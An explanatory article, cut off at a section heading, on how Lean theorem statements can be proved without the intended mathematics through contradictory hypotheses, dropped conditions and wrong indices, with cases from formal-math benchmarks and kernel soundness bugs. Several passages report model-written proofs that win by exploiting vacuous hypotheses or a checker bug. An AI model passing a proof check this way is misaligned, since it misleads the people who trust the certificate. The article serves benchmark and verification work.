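# How a formal theorem statement can be proved without the intended mathematics: contradictory hypotheses, misplaced quantifiers, dropped constraints and wrong number types

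## What does a machine-checked proof certify, and what does it leave open?

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s, is one of the main proof assistants, and most mathematics in Lean builds on the definitions and theorems in its library, Mathlib. A proof assistant checks, step by step, whether a proof establishes a formal statement, meaning a theorem written in the assistant's language. But *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean developers' Language Reference, states that Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

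A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as the informal statement it formalizes. Otherwise it is a misformalization. Some misformalizations are false, so nobody can prove them. Others are true for reasons that have little to do with the intended mathematics. Their assumptions may contradict each other, a "for all" may be in the wrong place, a condition may be missing, or a number type may change what subtraction means. The checker is right to accept a proof of such a statement, because the proof is valid for the statement as written.

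This matters more as proofs become too long for people to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker on it and reported "full confidence". No one will read the whole proof, but people still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

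### How a Lean theorem is built

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem double_pos (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 0 < n + n := by omega
```

The variable `n` comes after the name and ranges over the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. The second pair of brackets holds a hypothesis, a condition that the theorem assumes. Its label `h` lets the proof refer to it. The colon after the brackets introduces the goal, which is what the theorem concludes, and the proof follows `:=`. Here the proof calls `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic on whole numbers. A tactic is a small program that constructs a proof so the user doesn't have to write it out.

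Nothing in the logic depends on which side of the colon a condition stands. As Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, authors may move a hypothesis to the right of the colon and write it as an "if", and a chain of such "ifs" amounts to a single "if" with "and" between the conditions. A theorem with hypotheses H₁ to Hₖ and goal G is therefore one claim:

for all values of the variables, if H₁ and … and Hₖ, then G.

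Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes two stages. First, the elaborator translates the user's input into a much plainer core language and fills in whatever was left implicit. Then the kernel, a small program that only does checking, tests the result against the rules of the logic. Tactics such as `omega` run in the first stage. A faulty tactic could fail to find a proof or build a bad one, but anything it built would still have to pass the kernel's check. The kernel checks only the elaborated statement, including any detail that the elaborator supplied and the author never looked at.

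By design, the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, and a finished proof carries no information beyond the fact that the proposition is true. A one-word proof has the same standing as a ten-thousand-line one, so the kernel's acceptance alone gives no hint that a supposedly hard theorem was proved too easily.

Lean has two ways to assert something without proving it. The keyword `sorry` stands in for any missing proof. People use it to sketch long arguments and fill in the gaps later, and Lean prints a warning wherever it occurs. The keyword `axiom` declares a statement true. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, and the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives a two-line example in which a user declares `False` as an axiom and then proves 2 = 5. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through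 other theorems, including any use of `sorry`, which appears as `sorryAx`. A finished proof should depend on no axioms other than the standard three, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

A hypothesis never appears on that list, because it is part of the theorem's statement. This makes contradictory hypotheses harder to spot than contradictory axioms. They do less damage, though, because they affect only the theorem that contains them, while a false axiom can undermine every theorem in the file.

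Machines now write many formal statements and most of the long proofs. Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements or proofs, and a prover is an automated system that searches for proofs of formal statements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took 17 hours to formalize and verify the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Researchers compare provers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of formal problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes five steps in producing a benchmark score: somebody poses an informal problem, a person or a model translates it into Lean, a prover attempts it, the kernel checks the attempt, and a script counts the passes. The kernel gives certainty only at the fourth step, so it does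 not catch translation errors made at the second.

### Why a contradiction proves everything

Two facts of elementary logic explain how a theorem can be true for the wrong reason.

In mathematics, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. General claims need this rule, though it can look arbitrary. For example, every natural number above 5 is above 3. That claim covers n = 4, where it reads "if 4 > 5 then 4 > 3", and n = 2, where it reads "if 2 > 5 then 2 > 3". If either of these counted as false, the general claim would be false too.

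The second is the principle of explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*, by which anything follows from a contradiction. The usual derivation takes four lines.

1. P. (Given.)
2. Not P. (Given.)
3. P or Q. (From line 1, since a true statement stays true when one adds "or" and anything else.)
4. Q. (From lines 3 and 2, since at least one of P and Q holds, and P does not.)

Q first appears in line 3 and can be any statement, even one unrelated to P. Anyone who wants to block the conclusion has to reject the step in line 3 or the one in line 4, and mathematicians routinely use both kinds of step.

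Lean reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps. It defines "not P" as "P implies `False`", where `False` is a proposition that has no proof. Applying a proof of not-P to a proof of P therefore gives a proof of `False`, and a built-in rule, `False.elim`, turns that into a proof of any goal. Line 4 of the derivation also uses this rule in Lean, because getting Q from "P or Q" requires arguing by cases, and `False.elim` proves Q in the case where P holds.

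Now take a theorem about a natural number that is both below 3 and above 5, with a goal that is plainly absurd:

```lean
theorem toy (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) : 0 = 1 := by omega
```

Lean accepts it. The documentation in Lean's *omega* describes how: the tactic adds the negation of the goal to the hypotheses and looks for a contradiction among them all. It rewrites `h₂` as n ≥ 6, finds that this clashes with the upper bound in `h₁`, and stops. The goal plays no part. Written out by hand, the same theorem follows the pattern of the derivation:

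```lean
theorem toy' (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) : 0 = 1 :=
  absurd (Nat.lt_trans h₂ h₁) (by decide)
```

Chaining 5 < n and n < 3 gives 5 < 3, which is the P of the derivation. The tactic `decide` computes that 5 < 3 is false, which gives not-P. The library function `absurd` takes P and not-P and returns a proof of any goal, so the second line would still work if Fermat's Last Theorem replaced `0 = 1`.

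The checker is right to accept `toy`. The theorem makes a claim about every natural number, but its hypotheses require the number to be both below 3 and above 5. No number satisfies both, so the "if" part is false in every instance, which makes every instance true. The theorem is useless, however, because applying it to a number requires proofs of both hypotheses for that number, and no number has them. For the same reason, nobody can use `toy` to show that 0 = 1.

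A kernel could not refuse all arguments from contradictory assumptions, since sound proofs and programs depend on them. The Lean Language Reference's *Truth* includes a function that labels natural numbers "Small" if they are below 11, "Large" if above 13, "Odd" if odd, and "Twelve" otherwise. An extra branch is for any number that fits none of the first three categories and is not 12. No such number exists, so `False.elim` can close the branch without an invented return value. Proofs by cases routinely rule out impossible cases this way. Contradictory assumptions are a problem only when they belong to the theorem itself rather than to one branch of its proof.

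### Four verdicts on a formal statement

The table gives four attempts to state Euclid's theorem in Lean. The theorem is that for every natural number N there is a prime larger than N. In Lean, `∃` means "there exists" and `∧` means "and".

| Verdict | Formal statement | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | `(N : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ Nat.Prime p` | Makes Euclid's claim |
| False | `(N : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p < N ∧ Nat.Prime p` | The inequality is reversed, and the claim fails at N = 0 |
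| Vacuous | `(N : ℕ) (h : N < 0) : ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ Nat.Prime p` | The author meant to require 0 < N, but no natural number is below 0 |
| Trivial | `(N : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, N < p` | Primality is missing, so p = N + 1 will do |

A theorem is vacuous when its hypotheses cannot all hold at once, as in `toy`. It is trivial when the hypotheses can hold but the goal follows without the intended mathematics. The last row represents a wider group of statements that are true but differ from the intended one, and not all of these are easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a benchmark problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality occurs. The formal version keeps only the inequality, so proving it may take real work but leaves the equality cases unsolved.

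The verdicts overlap because they answer two questions: whether the statement is true and whether it is the intended one. A vacuous theorem is true but almost always unfaithful. A statement can also be faithful but false, if the informal claim was wrong. For example, one source text in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that no better encoding could repair it. The goal in the table's vacuous row is Euclid's theorem, which holds with or without the impossible hypothesis `h`, so a prover could give Euclid's full argument without using `h`. The theorem would still be vacuous, because that depends on the hypotheses and not on the proof.

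The same kind of slip can lead to different outcomes. A forgotten hypothesis, for instance, can make a problem trivial, vacuous or false, depending on where in the statement the condition belonged. If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof rules out only the false outcome. A statement in any of the table's other three rows can still have a proof that the kernel accepts.

### Errors in the statement and bugs in the checker

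The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. The proof passed only because Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain nested type definitions. In their postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers call this a bug in the implementation, not in Lean's theory, and say they pushed a fix one hour after it was reported.

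Other faults lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiler. For a one-byte slice of a string at a very large position, the logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. A proof that relied on both could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. `#print axioms` exposed the problem, because a proof that trusts the compiler carries an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the developers fixed three more soundness issues in the kernel, which AI adversarial testing had found.

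Like `toy`, all these cases involve a contradiction. In the Collatz and Fermat cases, though, the theorem was stated correctly and the proof was invalid, whereas `toy` has a valid proof but contradictory assumptions. Developers can deal with bugs in the checker by patching the kernel, writing independent kernels in other languages and running a proof through several of them. These measures don't catch a vacuous theorem, because every correct kernel must accept it. The Lean developers recommend a series of increasingly strict checks, ending with a tool that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Even with this tool, they list human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks.

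Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, placed both kinds of fault on one scale of ways an AI-written proof can look believable when it is not. The scale runs from "some inconsistent variables put before the theorem" at the simple end to exploiting a true soundness bug at the sophisticated end.

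## What happens when a condition is dropped?

To see why the place of a forgotten condition matters, take a theorem of the form

for all x, if H(x) then C(x)

and suppose that H consists of two conditions, H₁ and H₂. An author who forgets H₂ gets a theorem about every x that satisfies H₁, including the ones that H₂ was there to exclude. This theorem is stronger than the intended one, meaning that it implies the intended one. If C has two parts and the author forgets C₂, the theorem claims less about each x, so it is weaker. Both implications have one-line proofs in Lean:

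```lean
example (H₁ H₂ C : ℕ → Prop) (s : ∀ x, H₁ x → C x) :
    ∀ x, H₁ x ∧ H₂ x → C x := fun x h => s x h.1

example (H C₁ C₂ : ℕ → Prop) (f : ∀ x, H x → C₁ x ∧ C₂ x) :
    ∀ x, H x → C₁ x := fun x h => (f x h).1
```

In the first proof, `s` is the theorem without H₂. Given an x that satisfies both conditions, the proof passes only the first condition to `s`. In the second, `f` is the full theorem, and the proof discards half of its conclusion.

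The stronger theorem may be false in the extra cases, which would make it impossible to prove. But if it is proved, the intended theorem follows immediately. When part of the goal is missing, a proof of the resulting weaker theorem leaves part of the intended theorem unproved.

A theorem with fewer assumptions is stronger and usually harder to prove, but sometimes the dropped assumption was redundant. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a 1962 olympiad problem whose formal version omits the condition that √(3−x) − √(x+1) is positive. Another hypothesis already requires this difference to be more than 1/2, so the omission doesn't change the problem.

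### Polarity

Logicians track these effects using polarity. A part of a statement has positive polarity if strengthening it strengthens the whole statement, and negative polarity if strengthening it weakens the whole. The whole statement is positive. Working inwards from there, polarity flips inside the "if" half of an implication and under a "not", and stays the same under "and", "or", "for all" and "there exists". A theorem's goal is therefore positive and its hypotheses are negative.

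The same English phrase can express a negative or a positive condition. "Every d with d > 1" means "for all d, if d > 1, then …", which makes the condition negative. "Some d with d > 1" means "there is a d such that d > 1 and …", which makes it positive. Dropping "with d > 1" strengthens the first statement and weakens the second.

The second case often leads to triviality. A witness is a concrete object that satisfies an existence claim, and the conditions on it may be all that makes the claim interesting. Every composite number n has a divisor d with 1 < d < n. Without the two bounds, the theorem looks like this:

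```lean
theorem divisor (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 1 < n) (h₂ : ¬ Nat.Prime n) :
    ∃ d : ℕ, d ∣ n := ⟨1, one_dvd n⟩
```

The proof uses 1 as the witness and cites the library fact that 1 divides everything. It uses neither hypothesis, so it would also work for a prime n. Restoring only one bound is not enough, because d = 1 still satisfies d < n and d = n satisfies 1 < d.

When a condition is in the "if" half of a hypothesis, the two flips cancel out and the condition is positive. For example, suppose a theorem about a natural number n has the hypothesis "for all p, if p is prime and p divides n, then p < 10". Without "p is prime", the hypothesis requires every divisor of n to be below 10. Since n divides itself, the theorem now covers only the numbers from 1 to 9 instead of infinitely many. In worse examples, no cases remain and the theorem is vacuous.

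| Place | Error | Effect on the statement | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Condition dropped | Stronger | No real change, harder, or false |
| Hypothesis | Condition added | Weaker | No real change, easier, or vacuous |
| Goal | Part dropped | Weaker | Easier, or trivial |
| Goal | Part added | Stronger | Harder, or false |
| Witness in the goal | Condition dropped | Weaker | Easier, often trivial |
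| "If" half of a hypothesis | Condition dropped | Weaker | Easier, or vacuous |
| Either side of "if and only if" | Any change | No general rule | Any of the above |

The last row has no rule because "A if and only if B" contains both "if A then B" and "if B then A", so each side is positive in one implication and negative in the other.

### 997 points in the same place

In Problem 2 of the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, there are 997 points in a plane, and the midpoint of every pair is red. Contestants had to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, first encoded the points as `points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ`, a function that gives each of 997 labels a position in the plane. Such a function can give two labels the same position. In ordinary English, "997 points" means 997 different points, but in Lean this must be stated as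 a hypothesis. Without it the theorem is false, because if all the labels share one position, there is only one midpoint.

The usual proof relies on the hypothesis that the points are distinct. It starts with the two points A and B that are farthest apart. The midpoints between A and the other 996 points are all different because the points are, and they all lie in the disc centred at A whose radius is half the distance AB. The same is true for B. The two discs touch only at the midpoint of AB, so there are at least 996 + 996 − 1 = 1,991 red points.

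The same Lean version contained another error, which made the goal easier to prove. It took midpoints over all pairs of labels, including a label paired with itself, so every original point counted as red. For distinct points, A and B would then be red as well, and the argument above would give at least 1,993 red points, when the goal requires only 1,991. Adding only the missing hypothesis would have made the problem provable but slightly too easy. The later CombiBench version corrects both errors by adding the hypothesis `Function.Injective points`, which requires different labels to have different positions, and leaving out the self-pairs.

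### Half a goal

A missing part of the goal is harder to notice, because the theorem stays true and provers can still prove it. The problem mentioned earlier whose formal version lost its equality cases is Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For a triangle with sides a, b and c, contestants had to prove that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

and to determine when equality occurs. The problem is in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems that circulates in several versions. The version that OpenAI and others used has the shortened goal. The company Harmonic wrote a fuller one, which calls the sum d and has the goal `0 ≤ d ∧ (d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c))`. One direction of the added part is immediate, since all three terms vanish in an equilateral triangle. The other direction, that no other triangle gives zero, needs a proof.

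Harmonic's version still leaves out part of the original task, because contestants had to find the answer and the formal goal states it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) restores this part in a corrected, competition-level edition of the benchmark. Where the original contest did not give the answer, this edition replaces it in the formal statement with a `sorry`, so a prover has to supply the answer and then prove it.

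Problem 6 of the 1981 IMO defines a function f by three rules and requires the value of f(4, 1981), which is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3. The goal in miniF2F is only to prove the recurrence f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the recurrence is a step towards the value but does not give it. A solver would also need the starting value f(4, 0) = 13.

### Do omissions usually make problems easier?

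Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses, missing subgoals and missing constraints together as specification errors. They write that such an error, taken alone, typically makes a problem easier because it leaves "fewer constraints, fewer subgoals to prove". They are right about subgoals and about constraints on a witness, but dropping an ordinary hypothesis typically makes a problem harder, as their own examples show.

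The olympiad problem with the 997 points became false. So did the ProverBench problem about integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, the one whose source text swaps two variables. In the source, u is short for y − 2x, but the Lean version declares u as a new integer and never connects it to x and y. The definition of u was in effect a hypothesis, and without it the theorem has to hold for every integer u. It fails for x = 0, y = 1 and u = 0, which satisfy the equation, because the goal would require 0 to be a power of 2 + √3. This counterexample works even with the swap corrected.

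Results from provers also fit the rule. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with machine-proven defects that made them unprovable, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina solved two. These problems had various kinds of defects, so the test is better evidence about false statements in general than about missing hypotheses. When Ospanov and colleagues corrected miniF2F, provers did worse on the problems that had been far too simple and better on those that had been unprovable. The simplifications they list include "adding helpful assumptions", which is the opposite of dropping one.

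Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis comes from ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate problems. It is Exercise 3.8 in a linear algebra textbook by Sheldon Axler. The exercise takes a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to a vector space W. The null space of T is the set of vectors that T sends to zero, and the range is the set of all its outputs. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space only in the zero vector and that T maps onto the whole range. The Lean version does not require V to be finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call that condition essential and say the result may fail without it, but the Lean version is still true and no easier to prove.

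The statement still holds in Lean. Let U be a complement of the null space, which means that the two meet only in zero and every v in V is a sum u + k, with u in U and k in the null space. Then T(v) = T(u) + T(k) = T(u), so T maps U onto its whole range. This argument doesn't depend on the dimension of V, only on the null space having a complement. The axiom of choice guarantees a complement for every subspace of every vector space, because any basis of the subspace can be extended to a basis of the whole space, and the added vectors span a complement. Choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms, and the general result is in Mathlib as `Submodule.exists_isCompl`.

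Differentiation of real polynomials is an infinite-dimensional example. Its null space consists of the constants. The polynomials with no constant term form a complement, and every polynomial is the derivative of one of them. Axler probably assumed finite dimension because students at that point in the book know the theorem about complements only for finite-dimensional spaces. Without the axiom of choice, some subspaces may have no complement, so the concern would be justified there.

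The ProofNet statement is unfaithful to the exercise, but it is true and stronger, so any proof of it also solves the exercise. It isn't noticeably harder to prove, since both versions follow from the same library fact. Changing it to match the textbook would make it faithful but wouldn't close a loophole.

### Conditions missing from the source

A condition can be missing even when the translator copies everything, because the original text never stated it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Lean collection of 7,559 mathematical statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures, and has a category for source texts that rely on an unstated convention. One example is from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. Let A and B be sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. Must some sum of an element of A and an element of B be composite? The first Lean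 version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1 both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer is no for a reason unrelated to the intended problem. Green meant the question for large N, and the corrected version includes that condition.

The statement of Problem 978, on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, needed several additions. The problem concerns polynomials f with integer coefficients that do not factor into simpler ones. A whole number is m-th-power-free if no m-th power greater than 1 divides it. For example, 12 is cube-free but not square-free, since 4 divides it. The original question was "Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k-2)-power-free?", where k is the degree of f.

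A polynomial may have no power-free values because one number divides them all. For example, x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) + 24 has degree 4. The product of four consecutive integers is always a multiple of 24, so every value of the polynomial is a multiple of 24 and hence of 8 = 2³, and none is cube-free. Erdös (1953), in *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials*, had dealt with this problem for the exponent k − 1. He observed that any such fixed divisor must divide k!, and that 2^(k−1) divides k! when k is a power of 2. For those degrees, he therefore added the hypothesis that at least one value of f is not a multiple of 2^(k−1).

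The open question lowers the exponent to k − 2, and then other degrees cause trouble as well. For k = 5, k! is 120, which is a multiple of 8 = 2^(k−2). The polynomial

x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x + 8 = (x − 2)(x − 1)x(x + 1)(x + 2) + 8

does not factor, and every value is a multiple of 8, because the product of five consecutive integers is a multiple of 120. None of its values is cube-free, so the answer to the question as first worded is no.

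The Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* gained hypotheses over successive versions. In March 2026, the degree k only had to exceed 2. For a cubic, k − 2 is 1, and the only integers not divisible by any first power above 1 are 1 and −1. A cubic takes those values at most a few times, so the statement was false. By May, Google DeepMind had raised the minimum degree to 4, excluded powers of 2 and required a positive leading coefficient. Both versions also had a hypothesis on fixed divisors, but it ruled out only those of the form p^(k−1), where p is prime. The polynomial above satisfies that hypothesis, because its value at 0 is 8 and no fourth power above 1 divides 8, so it refutes the May version too. The refined wording in *Formal Conjectures* has the right exponent, k − 2.

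That wording also excludes degrees that are powers of 2, so the refined general question no longer covers the best-known case of the problem, n⁴ + 2, which has degree 4. Erdös ended his 1953 paper by remarking that he could not prove that n⁴ + 2 is square-free for infinitely many n. The Lean file has to list this case separately. With the correct hypothesis on fixed divisors, there is no need to exclude these degrees, because the hypothesis already rules out every counterexample that the exclusion would.

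### A condition on the wrong variable

Erdős Problem 480 is about an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1. Chung and Graham (2016) study the quantity n·|x_m − x_{m+n}|, in which n is the gap between the positions of the two terms. The intended claim, which they proved, is that infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

|x_{m+n} − x_m| ≤ 1/(√5·n).

The gap n must not be zero. If n = 0, the left side compares a term with itself and equals 0. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the right side is also 0 and the inequality holds. If n = 0 were allowed, the pairs (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), ... would prove the theorem without the intended mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite this problem as one where an AI system exposed a faulty formalization, and they say it had m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0.

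The Lean text in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 480* has a further problem. Its inequality is |x_{m+n} − x_n| ≤ 1/(√5·n), with x_n where x_m should be. The gap between the indices is therefore m, and the text's condition m ≠ 0 correctly stops a term from being compared with itself. But the bound now shrinks with the position n instead of the gap.

That makes the theorem much easier to prove. If only finitely many pairs satisfied the inequality, then from some position onwards, any two terms x_i and x_j with i < j would be more than 1/(√5·i) apart. If we centre an interval of length 1/(√5·i) on each of these x_i, no two intervals overlap, because half the sum of their lengths is less than the distance between their centres. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the total length of the intervals is infinite, and they cannot all fit in a bounded stretch of the line. This argument works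 with any positive number in place of √5, whereas the difficulty of the real theorem lies entirely in the size of the constant.

The English description on the same page has the same wrong index, so comparing it with the Lean text would not reveal the mistake. Changing only m ≠ 0 to n ≠ 0 would not fix the statement, because with m = 0 allowed, the left side becomes |x_n − x_n| = 0 and every pair (0, n) satisfies the inequality. A correct repair has to change both the index in the inequality and the condition.

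## How do hypotheses come to contradict each other?

The most direct way to make a hypothesis contradictory is to drop a condition from its "if" part. Suppose the hypothesis should read "for all n, if n > 0 then P(n)". Without n > 0, it also requires P(0). When P(0) is false, no object satisfies the hypothesis, even if P(n) holds for every other n.

This slip is easy to make in Lean because its natural numbers start at 0, while "for all n" in a textbook often means n ≥ 1. Lean also treats P(0) as an ordinary statement that is either true or false, because Mathlib's functions return default values outside their natural domains, such as 0 for 1/0.

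### One case too many

FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level, includes a problem about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … For every positive integer n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ for every such n. The condition determines the terms one by one: a₁ = 2, then a₂ = 4 − 2 = 2, a₃ = 8 − 2 = 6 and a₄ = 16 − 2 − 2 = 12.

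The intended proof relies on the idea of counting strings of the letters A and B. There are 2ⁿ such strings of length n. Each consists of one or more copies of a shortest block, whose length d divides n. So a_d is the number of blocks of length d that are not repetitions of a shorter block. Each such block of length n has n different rotations, so these blocks fall into groups of n, and n divides aₙ.

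The Lean version needs no idea at all. In the code below, the statement is the benchmark's and the last two lines prove it:

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that this version does not exclude n = 0, and `ha 0` is that case. Every natural number divides 0, but Mathlib's `divisors` always returns a finite set, and it returns the empty set for 0. An empty sum is 0 and 2⁰ is 1, so `h` amounts to 0 = 1. The tactic `simp`, which simplifies expressions using library facts, reduces this to `False` and closes the goal.

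The missing condition has to be restored in both `ha` and the goal. If the author restored it only in `ha`, some sequences would satisfy the hypothesis, but the theorem would be false. The goal would still cover n = 0, where it requires 0 to divide a₀, which is true only if a₀ is 0. The corrected hypothesis doesn't restrict a₀, so it could be 1. The original theorem could be proved despite this case only because its hypothesis was contradictory.

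In that example one hypothesis is impossible by itself. An earlier version of CombiBench had a theorem in which it takes two. Problem C6 from the 2011 IMO shortlist is about an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b. A period is a shift that leaves the word unchanged, and the minimal period N of W is greater than 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer. A finite, nonempty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The problem is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. The Lean version had three hypotheses about N:

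```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last hypothesis, `hW'`, is meant to make N the minimal period by requiring that no smaller number is a period. "Minimal period" means the smallest positive period, but the Lean version omits "positive". A shift by 0 leaves every word unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. Since `hN` makes N positive, `hW'` requires that 0 not be a period, which is a contradiction. If N could be 0, there would be no contradiction, because no natural number is below 0 and `hW'` would exclude nothing.

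Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof of this theorem that a model wrote. With the routine steps shortened, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem imosl_2011_c6 ... := by
  exfalso
  have h₀ : 0 < N := Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN
  have h₁ : ¬Function.Periodic W 0 := hW' 0 h₀
  have h₂ : Function.Periodic W 0 := fun z => by simp
  exact h₁ h₂
```

The command `exfalso` first replaces the goal with `False`, so the goal no longer mentions ubiquitous words. The next line derives 0 < N from `hN`. The proof then gets "0 is not a period" from `hW'`, shows that 0 is a period because z + 0 = z, and uses this contradiction to prove `False`.

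Adding 0 < N' to `hW'` repairs the statement. The repaired version is not vacuous, because it has a witness, an object that satisfies all the hypotheses. For n = 1, the word …aabaabaab… is a witness, since its minimal period is 3, which is greater than 2¹. It also satisfies the conclusion, because aa, ab and ba all appear in it, which makes a ubiquitous. At least two people on the CombiBench team reviewed every problem before release, according to *CombiBench*, a discussion Liu (2025) started on the Lean community's forum. But a reviewer thinking of positive numbers could easily miss the error, because "no smaller number is a period" sounds right.

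The extra case can also be at the far end of a range. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example about positive real numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, with the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁. This convention avoids treating the last term of a cyclic sum separately. The Lean version has a sequence of n + 1 terms and requires both that the whole sequence increase strictly and that its last term equal its first. These requirements contradict each other whenever n is at least 1. The Lean version should have required only the first n terms to increase.

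The two requirements are compatible only when n = 0, because a sequence with a single term is trivially increasing, and that term equals itself. Searching for a contradiction between these two hypotheses would therefore fail, even though they exclude every sequence that the problem is about.

### Plausible one by one

Substituting a boundary value exposes all the errors above. Other hypotheses look reasonable even at the boundaries and contradict each other only because of some further mathematics. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a case from their project to formalize the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

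The entry, number 7.13.5, concerns the Fresnel integral, which DLMF's *§7.2 Definitions* gives as

C(z) = ∫₀ᶻ cos(πt²/2) dt.

Here z can be any complex number. *§7.13 Zeros* describes an infinite set of zeros zₙ = xₙ + iyₙ in the first quadrant, where both parts are positive, ordered by increasing absolute value. For large n, it gives the leading-order approximations xₙ ≈ λ and yₙ ≈ ln(πλ)/(πλ), where λ = √(4n − 1), so the zeros move to the right and approach the real axis as n increases.

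The Lean version makes four assumptions about a sequence z of complex numbers:

- `hzero`: every term is a zero of C.
- `hquad`: every term is in the first quadrant.
- `hmono`: the real parts strictly increase.
- `hall`: every zero of C in the first quadrant occurs in the sequence.

Ordering the zeros by real part instead of absolute value causes a problem because of zeros that are not in the DLMF's table. Those in the table are in the same order either way. According to DLMF's *§7.4 Symmetry*, C(iz) = iC(z), so i times any zero is also a zero. C is also real on the real axis, so if x + iy is a zero, its complex conjugate x − iy is too. Multiplying that by i gives y + ix, which must also be a zero. Every zero in the first quadrant therefore has a mirror image there, with its real and imaginary parts swapped.

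| n | Zero in the DLMF's table | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.744 + 0.306i | 0.306 + 1.744i |
| 2 | 2.651 + 0.253i | 0.253 + 2.651i |
| 3 | 3.320 + 0.224i | 0.224 + 3.320i |
| 4 | 3.876 + 0.205i | 0.205 + 3.876i |
| 5 | 4.361 + 0.191i | 0.191 + 4.361i |

The real parts of the mirror images shrink towards 0 but never reach it. If a sequence satisfied all four hypotheses, its first term would have the smallest real part in the sequence, by `hmono`. But some mirror image has a smaller real part, and by `hall` it is in the sequence too. So no such sequence exists, just as the integers can't be listed in increasing order because there is no smallest one to start from.

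A vacuous theorem can be hard to prove. A prover needs the symmetry of C and some information about where its zeros are to reach the contradiction here. The argument above relies on the imaginary parts shrinking, which itself follows from the approximation that the theorem was supposed to establish. An AI judge had accepted the statement as faithful, and only a vacuity check revealed the error.

`hall` is a more basic mistake than the ordering, to which Mei and Douglas attribute the contradiction. Ordering by absolute value, as the DLMF does, would not remove the contradiction, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so no sequence with strictly increasing absolute values can contain both. The DLMF describes "an infinite set of zeros", not all the zeros in the quadrant, and goes on to list the mirror images among the other zeros. The zeros in its table satisfy `hzero`,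 `hquad` and `hmono` but not `hall`, because 0.306 + 1.744i is not among them. A repair could restrict both `hquad` and `hall` to zeros whose imaginary part is smaller than their real part, which would leave out the mirror images.

### Borrowed theorems

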